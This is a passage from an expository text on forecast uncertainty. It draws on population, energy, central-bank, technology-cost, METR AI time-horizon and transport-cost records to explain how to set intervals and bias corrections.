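County population forecasts offer a longer record. Rayer, Smith and Tayman (2009), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals for County Population Forecasts*, used census data from 1900 to 2000 for 2,482 US counties. They extrapolated each county's population with seven simple methods, dropped the highest and lowest results and averaged the rest. They used the same procedure for every decade, so the errors could not change because forecasters had learned or adopted new theories. The table shows the ten-year forecasts, with the sign converted so that a positive error means the population was larger than forecast.

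| Forecast for | Average size of error (%) | Average error with its sign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 12.2 | −2.2 |
| 1940 | 11.2 | −0.4 |
| 1950 | 11.2 | −2.9 |
| 1960 | 10.3 | −0.3 |
| 1970 | 9.6 | +2.4 |
| 1980 | 13.2 | +9.5 |
| 1990 | 7.8 | −4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.2 | +3.5 |

The size of the errors stayed between about 10% and 13% for six decades and then fell, which Rayer and colleagues attributed mostly to larger populations and steadier growth. The average signed error fluctuated around zero with no lasting direction. Rayer and colleagues concluded that past errors help predict how precise the next forecast will be, but are little help in predicting whether it will be too high or too low. Smith and Sincich had reached the same conclusion for US states in 1988. The stability is only approximate. Formal tests on the counties found weak evidence for it, although with almost 2,500 counties such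 tests detect even trivial differences.

The table also shows that recentring would have made the forecasts worse on average. Suppose a demographer had corrected each decade's forecasts by the average error of the decade before. The forecasts for 1990, which were 4% too high, would have gone up by another 9.5% because those for 1980 had been too low. Over the seven decades from 1940 to 2000, the average size of the bias would have grown from 3.3% to about 5.4%, and the correction would have helped in only two decades.

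Averaging over a long record can hide a bias as well as create a false one. In the master's thesis *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, Agovic (2026) applied the four methods of Kaack and colleagues to the EIA's monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, which looks up to two years ahead. Forecasts of US oil production look almost unbiased over the whole period from 2004 to 2024, but those for 12 months ahead were 8.7% too high on average until July 2008 and have been 3.1% too low since then. Forecasts of the benchmark price of natural gas were 2.5% too high in the earlier period and 16.5% too high in the later one, so a correction based on the earlier years would have been in the right direction but far too small.

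In Agovic's comparison, unlike Kaack and colleagues', the uncentred errors scored best for nearly all of the 17 quantities. This is weaker evidence for recentring than it seems, because Agovic appears to have scored the distributions on the same years that supplied the errors used to build them. A distribution that includes the average error of those years will fit them well. The comparison shows that the forecasts had been biased, but a user in 2010 would have needed to know that the bias would continue.

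The direction of a bias can also depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. Agovic found that the EIA's short-term outlook overestimated solar capacity, while earlier research had found that its long-term outlook underestimated the growth of renewables. Shifting either set of forecasts to correct for the other's bias would have made it worse.

### The Federal Reserve's bands

Central banks have faced the same choice in their published forecasts. Many publish fan charts, which show a forecast as a line surrounded by shaded bands that usually widen further into the future. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the method of the US Federal Reserve, which was then preparing to add fan charts to its quarterly projections. The paper lists the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the central banks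 of Australia, Canada and Sweden among others that used past errors to estimate the size of future ones. The Bank of England had published fan charts combining this evidence with its policymakers' judgment since the mid-1990s.

The Federal Reserve's band is the median forecast of its policymakers, plus or minus one root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error of past forecasts. The policymakers' own record of forecasts three years ahead was too short, so the Federal Reserve averaged the RMSEs of several forecasters over the previous 20 years, including its own staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two private surveys. This was reasonable because the forecasters were about equally accurate. For unemployment three years ahead, the RMSE was about 2 percentage points, so a forecast of 5% had a band from 3% to 7%.

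To interpret the band, Reifschneider and Tulip assume that future forecasts will be unbiased, that errors will be symmetric, and that about 70% of outcomes will fall inside it. The 70% comes from the normal distribution, which has 68% of its area within one standard deviation of the mean. Between 1996 and 2015, the share of outcomes inside the band ranged from 55% to 85%, depending on the variable and the lead time, and few of the differences from 68% were statistically significant. This test is easy to pass because the same errors were used to set the width of the bands.

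An RMSE treats bias differently from a standard deviation. If ē is the average error and s is the standard deviation of the errors around that average, then

RMSE² = s² + ē²

Past bias therefore widens both sides of a one-RMSE band around an uncorrected forecast. For the baker's ten errors, s is 9.3 and ē is 11, so the RMSE is 14.4 and the band around 120 loaves runs from 106 to 134. Recentring the forecast at 131 would give a narrower band, from 122 to 140.

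The difference was large for short-term interest rates. Forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate 13 quarters ahead were too high by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and their RMSE was about 2.6 points, so bias accounted for nearly half of the mean squared error. A user who corrected for the bias would have drawn the band from about 3.7 points below the forecast to 0.1 points above it, instead of 2.6 points on each side.

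Reifschneider and Tulip considered this bias and still recommended leaving the forecast in the centre. They argue that forecasters want to be right and should learn from their mistakes. They also attribute part of the bias to a gradual fall in the economy's normal interest rate, which was hard to see at the time, and point out that forecasters did lower their long-run expectations. For growth, unemployment and inflation, they found that chance could explain the average errors, and they blame much of the bias on rare events such as the 2008 financial crisis. The learning argument is less convincing for interest rates, because those forecasts had tended to be too high for about thirty years, since the mid-1980s.

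The width of the bands depends heavily on which years of errors are included. Errors for growth and unemployment were much larger in 1996–2015 than in 1988–2007, because the later window contains the whole financial crisis and its aftermath. Using the later window implicitly assumes one such crisis every 20 years. A longer record would include older conditions that may no longer apply. In earlier work, Tulip found that the RMSE of the Federal Reserve staff's growth forecasts was about 40% smaller after 1984 than before. The European Central Bank dealt with unusual years by dropping errors larger than two standard deviations, which makes the bands steadier but removes the events that the tails should allow for.

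The Federal Reserve allowed for current conditions by adding policymakers' judgments without changing the numbers. Each policymaker says whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to the 20-year average, and whether the risks lean up or down. From late 2007 to early 2013, a large majority said the outlook for growth and unemployment was more uncertain than average. Readers could see both the historical benchmark and how policymakers thought current uncertainty compared with it. The judgments about the direction of risks may be less informative than the benchmark, since a study of the Bank of England's fan charts cast doubt on the accuracy of the Bank's judgments about direction.

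The assumption of symmetric errors fails when interest rates are close to zero. Some central banks have set rates slightly below zero, but a rate of 0.5% still has far more room to rise than to fall. The past errors did not reflect this limit, because rates had been well above zero for most of the 20 years, and they were skewed in the opposite direction. At 13 quarters, 55% of Treasury bill outcomes fell within one RMSE of the forecast, and the rest all fell below that range. Moving the centre by the average error would have turned a forecast of 1% into −0.8%.

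Reifschneider and Tulip considered cutting the interest-rate band off at zero or slightly above. They warn that readers might then think the Federal Reserve had ruled out negative rates, and would not see how much probability was concentrated at the limit. AGI forecasts have a similar limit on one side, because an event that has not yet happened cannot have a date in the past.

### Deciding how far to move the centre

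These records suggest leaving the centre alone unless there is good evidence that a bias will last. A forecaster can start by counting how many independent errors have the same sign. If positive and negative errors are equally likely, m independent errors will all share a sign with probability 2^(1−m), which is 25% for three errors, 6% for five and 3% for six. Nine of the baker's ten errors are positive, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

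The count is less informative when the errors are not independent. The 30-year forecasts of Rayer and colleagues were too high on average for 1950, 1960 and 1970, and too low for 1980, 1990 and 2000. The three earlier forecasts all included the 1940s and the three later ones all included the 1970s, so each run of three misses could have come from a single unusual decade. Adding more counties would not have helped, because national changes affect many of them at once.

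Six forecasters who missed the same recession provide little more evidence of bias than one, because different forecasters' errors are highly correlated. In Reifschneider and Tulip's data, the correlations were typically between 0.85 and 0.98. Twenty years of three-year-ahead forecasts also contain only six or seven non-overlapping periods.

A stronger check is to hold back some of the record, as Kaack and colleagues did. The forecaster estimates the bias from the earlier years, corrects the later forecasts by that amount, and sees whether they improve. Repeating this with several different split dates is better, because a single split can make a temporary bias look permanent. Forecasters who search many quantities for a lasting bias will find a few by chance, so they need to test each one on years they didn't use in the search. The same check applies to AI forecasts, but their record leaves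 few years to hold back.

Between no correction and a full one, a forecaster can move the centre by part of the average error, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose that forecasts have a constant bias b and that independent errors vary around it with variance σ². If the forecaster estimates the bias from n past errors and moves the next forecast by a fraction k of their average, the expected squared error is

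σ² + (1 − k)²b² + k²σ²/n

The middle term is the bias that remains, and the last term is the noise that the correction adds because the estimate is uncertain. With no correction, the total is σ² + b². With a full correction, it is σ² + σ²/n. A full correction therefore helps only if the true bias is larger than σ/√n, the standard error of the average. The best fraction is

k = b² / (b² + σ²/n)

The forecaster doesn't know b or σ, but can estimate k from the record as 1 − (standard error ÷ average error)², or zero if that is negative. If the average error is twice its standard error, k is 0.75. If it is no larger than its standard error, k is zero and the forecast isn't corrected. The baker's average error of 11 has a standard error of 3.1, so k is 0.92 and the forecast should rise by about 10 loaves. If the ten errors were so related that they gave only as much information as two independent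 ones, k would fall to 0.60 and the correction to about 7 loaves.

This calculation assumes that the bias stays the same. If only half of it usually carries over from one period to the next, the forecaster should halve the correction. The forecaster can estimate the share that carries over by multiplying each period's average error by the next period's, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squares of the earlier errors. For the ten-year county forecasts, the result is about −0.2. A negative share means that the bias tended to reverse, but with only seven pairs of decades, the sensible correction is zero.

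The forecaster can widen the interval to account for any bias left uncorrected. After a shift of kē, the past errors have an RMSE of √(s² + (1 − k)²ē²) around the new centre. For the baker's forecast of 120 loaves, this gives the following bands.

| Share of past bias corrected | Centre | Band of one RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 106 to 134 |
| Half | 125.5 | 115 to 136 |
| All | 131 | 122 to 140 |

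Between the first row and the last, the upper end rises by only 6 loaves, while the lower end rises by 16. The upper end rises less because uncorrected bias widens the band in both directions, so the band already covers much of the range on the side where the past misses fell. With dates, the reverse would hold if events had tended to come earlier than forecast, and the choice of correction would change the late end of the band more than the early end.

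## How errors grow with lead time, and how capability errors become date errors

A 90% interval ten years ahead requires 19 resolved ten-year forecasts, which few forecasters have. Those with fewer can scale up the errors of shorter forecasts if they know how errors grow with lead time. Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out such a rule for technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and beer, and gathered out-of-sample forecast errors for each one from every possible starting year.

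### A random walk with drift

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. In Farmer and Lafond's model, it changes every year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

The shocks n are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift. Because y is a logarithm, a constant μ means a constant percentage change. For solar panels μ was about −0.10, so costs fell by roughly 10% a year.

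The more familiar way to extrapolate is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs. After a bad year, costs should return to that line the next year, whereas in a random walk the setback is permanent and the forecast starts again from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially at short lead times.

To forecast τ years ahead, they averaged the last m yearly changes to get an estimate of the drift, μ̂, and extended it from the latest cost. The error has two parts:

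error = (sum of the τ future shocks) + τ(μ − μ̂)

Each future shock has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so the first part has a variance of τK². The estimate μ̂ is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast repeats any mistake in μ̂ every year for τ years, which multiplies that variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the total is

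K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true speed of progress. The second comes from estimating that speed, and it shrinks as the data cover more years. The terms are equal when the lead time equals the number of yearly changes in the data. The typical error grows with the square root of the lead time for much shorter forecasts, and in proportion to the lead time for much longer ones.

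With m = 5, the standard deviation is 1.1K at one year and 5.5K at ten. Scaling the one-year errors by the square root of ten would give only 3.5K.

The forecaster doesn't know K either, and has to estimate it from the same few changes. If those changes happen to vary less than usual, the estimate K̂ is too small, and the next error can be large relative to it. Dividing each error by K̂√(τ + τ²/m) therefore gives a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. For m = 5, the multiplier is 1.53 instead of 1.28 for an 80% interval, and 2.78 instead of 1.96 for a 95% interval.

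The scaling also solves the problem of short records, because scaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and lead time. A one-year error for beer and a 15-year error for transistors can therefore be pooled.

### How well the pooled errors fitted

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but for most lead times they were about twice as large as predicted.

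The likely reason is autocorrelation. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another fast year, so shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each year's shock. At long lead times, and with plenty of data, this multiplies the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63, the factor is 1.9, and the typical error rises by almost 40%.

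Setting θ to 0.63 matched the size of the errors across nearly all 20 lead times, and the pooled errors followed the Student t distribution closely enough to pass a statistical test. The same test strongly rejected independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors, however, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. When they estimated θ for each technology from its own history, the average was only about 0.25, which the test also rejected. The higher value may be making up for something else the model lacks, such as speeds that change over time. They acknowledge that series this short cannot show whether the model is well specified.

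The choice of technologies also helped. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which trends would last. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slower than forecast at lead times beyond about 11 years, although few series were long enough to test this.

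An experience curve forecasts cost from cumulative production instead of time, assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested such curves on 51 products. They did only slightly better than the plain time trend, even though they were given the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have. Cumulative production mostly grew at a steady percentage rate, and when it does, the two methods have the same error variance, K²(τ + τ²/m).

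The analogous method for AI would link capability to computing power or research effort. On this evidence, it would add little to a time trend while those inputs keep growing steadily. It would be more useful for estimating what would happen if their growth slowed, which can't be done with a time trend.

### From a level to a date

Farmer and Lafond measure errors in level, meaning how far a cost was from its forecast in a given year. AGI forecasters want a date. Dividing the error in level by the yearly rate of progress gives the error in years.

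Suppose an AI capability has been doubling twice a year and must double six more times to reach some threshold, so the central forecast is three years. If the yearly noise K is one doubling and the forecaster has five years of data, the standard deviation of the level after three years is √(3 + 9/5), or about 2.2 doublings. At two doublings a year, that is an error of about 1.1 years. With autocorrelation of 0.63, the standard deviation rises to 2.7 doublings, or 1.4 years.

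If r is the yearly rate of progress, the general formula is

date error ≈ (K/r) × √(τ + τ²/m)

so the noise matters only relative to the speed. In the example K/r is 0.5. Farmer and Lafond's data give about the same ratio for transistors, whose log cost fell by 0.50 a year with noise of 0.24. DNA sequencing was faster but much noisier, falling by 0.84 a year with noise of 0.83. Across all 53 technologies, the faster ones tended to have more noise, so rapid progress doesn't by itself make dates easy to forecast.

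Overestimating the speed makes the event later than forecast by more than an equal underestimate makes it earlier, but the formula gives the same error on both sides. The wait is distance divided by speed, so a given change in speed alters the wait more when the speed is low. In the example, the central forecast is three years and the standard error of the estimated speed is K/√m, or 0.45 doublings a year. If the true speed is one standard error higher than estimated, 2.45 doublings a year, the wait is 2.4 years. If it is one standard error lower, 1.55, the wait is 3.9 years. At two standard errors, the waits are 2.1 and 5.4 years.

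Random shocks skew the dates too. Capability passes a threshold the first time it gets there, even if the trend line would have taken longer. For a random walk in continuous time with a known speed r, a distance a to cover and yearly noise K, the time of the first crossing has an inverse Gaussian distribution, with density

f(t) = a / (K√(2πt³)) × exp(−(a − rt)² / (2K²t))

This distribution is called the inverse Gaussian because it describes how long the walk takes to go a fixed distance, while a Gaussian, or normal, distribution describes how far the walk gets in a fixed time. The inverse Gaussian has mean a/r and variance aK²/r³. It gives no probability to dates in the past and has a long tail on the late side.

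The table shows the wait for six doublings under three sets of assumptions. The first and third rows use inverse Gaussian distributions with the speed fixed at two doublings a year. The second averages over speeds with a standard error of 0.45.

| Assumptions | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed known, K = 1 | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Speed uncertain, K = 1 | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |
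| Speed known, K = 2 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |

Not knowing the speed makes the 90% date more than seven months later but the 10% date only one or two months earlier. Doubling the noise moves both dates a lot. It also makes the median almost four months earlier, because a noisier path has more chances to reach the threshold early.

We can't tell from large past errors alone how much probability early dates should get. If forecasters misjudged the lasting speed of progress, with no bias either way, correcting for it mostly lengthens the late tail, but if progress came in unpredictable jumps, the correction also adds a good deal of probability to early dates.

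### METR's trend line

The best-known AI trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), its researchers timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how far ahead anyone is forecasting. Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

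Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Their central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. To get the interval, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times for each source of uncertainty to see how the date changed. The sources were the choice of tasks and models in the fit, chance differences between runs, the human completion times and some statistical choices.

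The interval left out future changes in the trend and any difference between the test tasks and real work. Kwa and colleagues thought these two omissions accounted for most of their uncertainty. They wrote that training models to act as agents and automating AI research could speed the trend up, while limits on computing power could slow it down. They also noted that the most recent models were improving faster. If the 2024–2025 trend continued, half the probability would fall in 2027 or earlier.

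METR's method also fits a fixed line, so shocks do not accumulate as they do in a random walk. If they did accumulate, Farmer and Lafond's formula would give an 80% interval about four years wide, assuming six years of data, a lead time of four years, autocorrelation of 0.63 and noise at half the yearly rate of progress, as for transistors. AI progress may have been steadier than that. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which is 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year. Two years are far too few to estimate the noise, but they suggest about half a doubling a year. That would give an interval of about 2.4 years, not much wider than METR's.

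### How the trend has moved since

Progress soon ran ahead of the 2025 line. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The line, which doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, was at about 2.7 hours that month. The error in level was therefore about +2.2 doublings. Multiplying that by 207 days gives the error in date, so 12-hour tasks arrived about 15 months early. The measurement is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would still put the model about seven months ahead of the line, and the upper end would put it more than two and a half years ahead.

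Some of the gap comes from a change in the test. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the one since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. Scores fell for older models and rose for recent ones. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

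Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. The table shows when models would reach 167 hours at each of METR's revised growth rates, starting from 12 hours in February 2026.

| Years used to estimate the speed | Doubling time | Date for one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Early 2027 |

All three dates fall before mid-2028, where the original 80% interval began, and the choice of starting point alone makes them differ by more than a year. Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows gave better forecasts, which favours the first row, but the costs they studied behaved as if each technology's speed of progress stayed constant. If the speed of AI progress changed in 2024, older data make the forecast worse. The latest speed may not last either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating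 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice the rate of 2024–2025.

The forecast has also become difficult to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the task set contains too few tasks that the best models fail. In November METR released an update with tasks that should take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Models did less well on work that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A forecast for one-month software tasks could therefore come true well before AI can do a month of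 research.

### Errors in the scale

A trend line can have the right slope and still be too high or too low. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

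That factor is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the 207-day rate. An error of this kind moves every future date by the same amount, whereas an error in the slope grows with lead time. The slope error therefore matters more for a threshold many doublings away.

Changing the definition of a capability can move its forecast date more than measurement error does. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is four to six times shorter if it has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. At 207 days per doubling, requiring that reliability delays the date by 14 to 18 months. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and that the models' performance matched the contractors' times. If a "one-month task" means a month of work for somebody who already knows the project, the date is 1.3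 to 2.4 years later. These shifts aren't forecast errors in the usual sense, but they would look like errors to somebody who scored the forecast with the other definition.

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not make it harder for AI by the same amount either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but barely at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The refitted curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did, mainly for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

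Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's original trend. The flat stretch covers too little of the range to distort the overall trend.

Extrapolation divides the remaining doublings by the yearly rate, which assumes that each doubling will take about as long as the last. The longest of METR's 2025 tasks took only about 30 hours, so the forecast for month-long tasks had no data on whether that assumption holds for longer work. If each doubling between 12 hours and a month were 50% harder than the earlier ones, the remaining wait would be 50% longer.

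### A trend across many benchmarks

Another way to reduce the dependence on one set of tasks is to combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula for a model's expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α says how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Because models overlap across benchmarks, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

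The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extended this trend three years, to October 2028, which adds 1.65 units, or about three times the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The same progress would take 2.5 years at 0.67 units a year and 3.7 years at 0.45, so the range of dates again stretches further late than early.

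Ho and colleagues also tested for a change in the rate and found one in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Both figures lie outside the 95% interval for the overall rate, because that interval covers uncertainty about the average, not how far the rate at a given time might differ from it. The 1.65 units would take 2.4 years at the faster rate and 4.7 years at the slower one. The change may partly be noise, since the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none. But METR's data suggest a similar acceleration at about the same time.

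Ho and colleagues then tested their method out of sample. They fitted the trend to data up to September 2024 and forecast the following year's models, which turned out slightly better than predicted. They attribute the error to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and began to appear just after the cutoff. They deliberately chose a cutoff close to the worst case for their method, so this error is a poor guide to typical ones. It is also a single error at a lead time of one year, whereas Farmer and Lafond had thousands of errors from 53 technologies.

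## Uplifts from past projects in infrastructure planning

A city planning its first metro has no past forecast errors of its own, but it can use those of cities that have already built one, much as Farmer and Lafond pooled the errors of 53 technologies. Planners call this reference class forecasting. They gather comparable finished projects and rank them by how far each went over budget. They then use the ranking to find the uplift, which is the percentage they must add to the new budget to reduce the chance of exceeding it to a level they can accept.

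### The outside view

The idea goes back to a 1977 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They thought that people underestimate costs and completion times because they concentrate on their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. Kahneman later called concentrating on one's own plan the inside view and looking at similar plans the outside view. He illustrated them with a team he had belonged to in Israel, which was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to need between 18 and 30 months, but they took eight years. A curriculum expert on the team had made the same sort of guess before recalling that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

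Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the inside view away. Their procedure starts from the average of comparable cases and moves part of the way towards the forecaster's own estimate:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between such estimates and the outcomes. If a team estimates two years, similar teams took eight years on average and ρ is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 6.2 years. Transport planners use a simpler version in which they raise the project's own estimate by a percentage taken from similar past projects, so a project with twice the estimate gets twice the budget.

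### From ranked overruns to a budget

The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed a standard procedure for applying the outside view for the UK Department for Transport. His *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004) defines a cost overrun as a percentage forecast error, which is the actual cost minus the estimate at the time of the decision to build, divided by that estimate, with inflation removed.

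Flyvbjerg found cost data for 353 projects, rejected 85 with poor data, and kept the 252 of the rest that were in Europe or North America. The table shows the uplift for three levels of risk.

| Type of project | Projects (UK projects) | 50% chance of overrun | 20% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 (128) | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 (3) | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 (4) | 23% | 55% | 83% |

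Suppose planners estimate that a metro will cost £300 million. About half of the 46 rail projects overran by more than 40%, so a budget of £420 million leaves a 50% chance of overrun. About nine of them overran by more than 57%, so £471 million leaves a 20% chance. For a 10% chance, the budget is £504 million. (Flyvbjerg's own worked example gives £504 million for the 20% chance, which seems to be a slip from one column to the next.)

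Flyvbjerg recommends the 50th-percentile uplift only for investors who can accept a high risk of overrun or who fund many projects, so that savings on some pay for overruns on others. A single project with no access to more money needs the 80th- or 90th-percentile uplift. Once construction starts, the uplift can shrink in proportion to the share of the budget spent. When the metro has spent 40% of its budget, an uplift of 57% falls to 34%.

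These uplifts are probably too low. Flyvbjerg could include only projects with available cost data, and managers whose projects went badly wrong have a reason to keep their figures private. Other managers may have picked whichever estimate made their project look best.

### One end of an interval

The baker from earlier could use the same method to avoid running out of bread. In the original list of ten errors, from −14 to +19, the ninth is +11, so with a forecast of 120 loaves the baker would bake 131. Two of the eleven gaps lie above that error, so the chance of running out is 18%. The 80% prediction interval from the same errors was 106 to 139. An uplift gives only the upper end of such an interval. If it leaves a 20% chance of overrun, it is the upper end of a 60% interval, which also leaves a 20% chance of a result below its lower end.

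Planners can ignore the lower end of the interval because a project that comes in under budget does them little harm. Some of the rail projects cost less than planned, but the size of their savings does not affect the uplift at the 80th percentile. Setting only an upper limit also takes fewer past cases. A 90% interval needs at least 19 errors, whereas an upper limit with a 10% chance of being exceeded needs only nine. Flyvbjerg suggests a minimum of about ten projects for a reference class. With ten, the uplift that leaves a 10% chance of exceeding the budget is the largest overrun among them.

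An uplift also corrects for bias, because it uses the raw errors without first subtracting their median. For rail, 40 points of the 57% uplift come from the median overrun and 17 from the spread of the errors. A planner who subtracted the median first would budget £351 million for the metro instead of £471 million. Bridges and tunnels have almost the same uplift at this level, 55%, but 23 points of it come from bias and 32 from spread.

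Uplifts go against the evidence from energy and population forecasts, where moving the centre by the past bias usually made forecasts worse. Flyvbjerg defends them on the grounds that overruns on transport projects had been high for 70 years with no sign of falling. The bias may also last because promoters are more likely to win approval with a low estimate, and Flyvbjerg found that few of the people involved had a direct interest in avoiding optimism. By contrast, a statistician forecasting electricity sales has less to gain from an error in one direction.

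### More projects and earlier estimates

The Department for Transport later commissioned an update from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database incorporates Flyvbjerg's. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) uses many more projects and covers delays as well as costs. It also gives uplifts for three stages of approval: the strategic outline case, the outline case and the full business case, when the government decides to build.

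| Overrun | Projects | Median at all stages | 20% chance, full case | 20% chance, outline case | 20% chance, strategic outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail cost | 355 | 19% | 60% | 77% | 121% |
| Road cost | 977 | 16% | 47% | 64% | 108% |
| Bridge and tunnel cost | 117 | 20% | 62% | 79% | 123% |
| Rail schedule | 133 | 20% | 61% | 78% | 73% |
| Road schedule | 340 | 11% | 57% | 74% | 69% |
| Bridge and tunnel schedule | 54 | 4% | 40% | 57% | 52% |

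The median rail overrun fell from 40% in the 2004 data to 19% in the newer study, while the uplift that leaves a 20% chance of overrun hardly changed, from 57% to 60%. The correction for bias was therefore much less stable than the upper limit. The fall in the median is more striking because the newer study removed all contingency (money set aside for surprises) from its estimates, which makes the same project's overrun look larger. Flyvbjerg's estimates included an unknown amount of it.

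The consultants had expected the median to fall as projects moved towards approval, but only the upper tail shrank. They suggest that planners adjust their first estimate too little, and that much of the risk remains until construction. Major changes to what a project will build affect only some projects, so they show up mainly in the tail.

The figures for the stages may contain less evidence than they seem to. For each type of transport project in the table, the cost uplift is exactly 17 points higher at the outline case than at the full case, and exactly 61 points higher at the strategic outline. Buildings and rolling stock show the same differences. Separate samples would be unlikely to match so exactly. The consultants seem to have estimated the effect of stage once and added it to every class. If so, the constant median is one finding repeated several times.

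The department asked for a peer review. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) judged the analysis rigorous on the whole, but could not repeat it because the data were confidential. They noticed that some values for different stages were identical to 13 decimal places, whereas they expected the median to change between stages, based on their own data on UK rail projects. They also asked the consultants to test the uplifts on projects left out of the calculation.

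Their main objection was to setting contingencies at the median. Suppose five projects are each estimated to cost £100 million and overrun by 0%, 0%, 10%, 20% and 120%. Raising each budget by the median overrun, 10%, gives a total of £550 million, but the projects cost £650 million. Raising them by the mean, 30%, gives the right total. They also questioned the consultants' practice of leaving out the top and bottom 5% of overruns when calculating means, because this too neglects extreme overruns, which are part of the risk.

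The department adopted these trimmed means for most types of project. In the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), the cost uplifts at the earliest stage are 46% for roads, 56% for rail and 55% for bridges and tunnels. At the full business case they are 20%, 30% and 28%. The £300 million metro would therefore be appraised at £468 million at the earliest stage and £390 million at the full business case. Planners use these figures only to compare a project's costs with its benefits, and set its contingency by assessing its own risks. The department has since issued a newer edition. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2024) announces a revision that moves the base year for prices from 2010 to 2023, which would not affect percentage uplifts.

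### The dispute over baselines and bias

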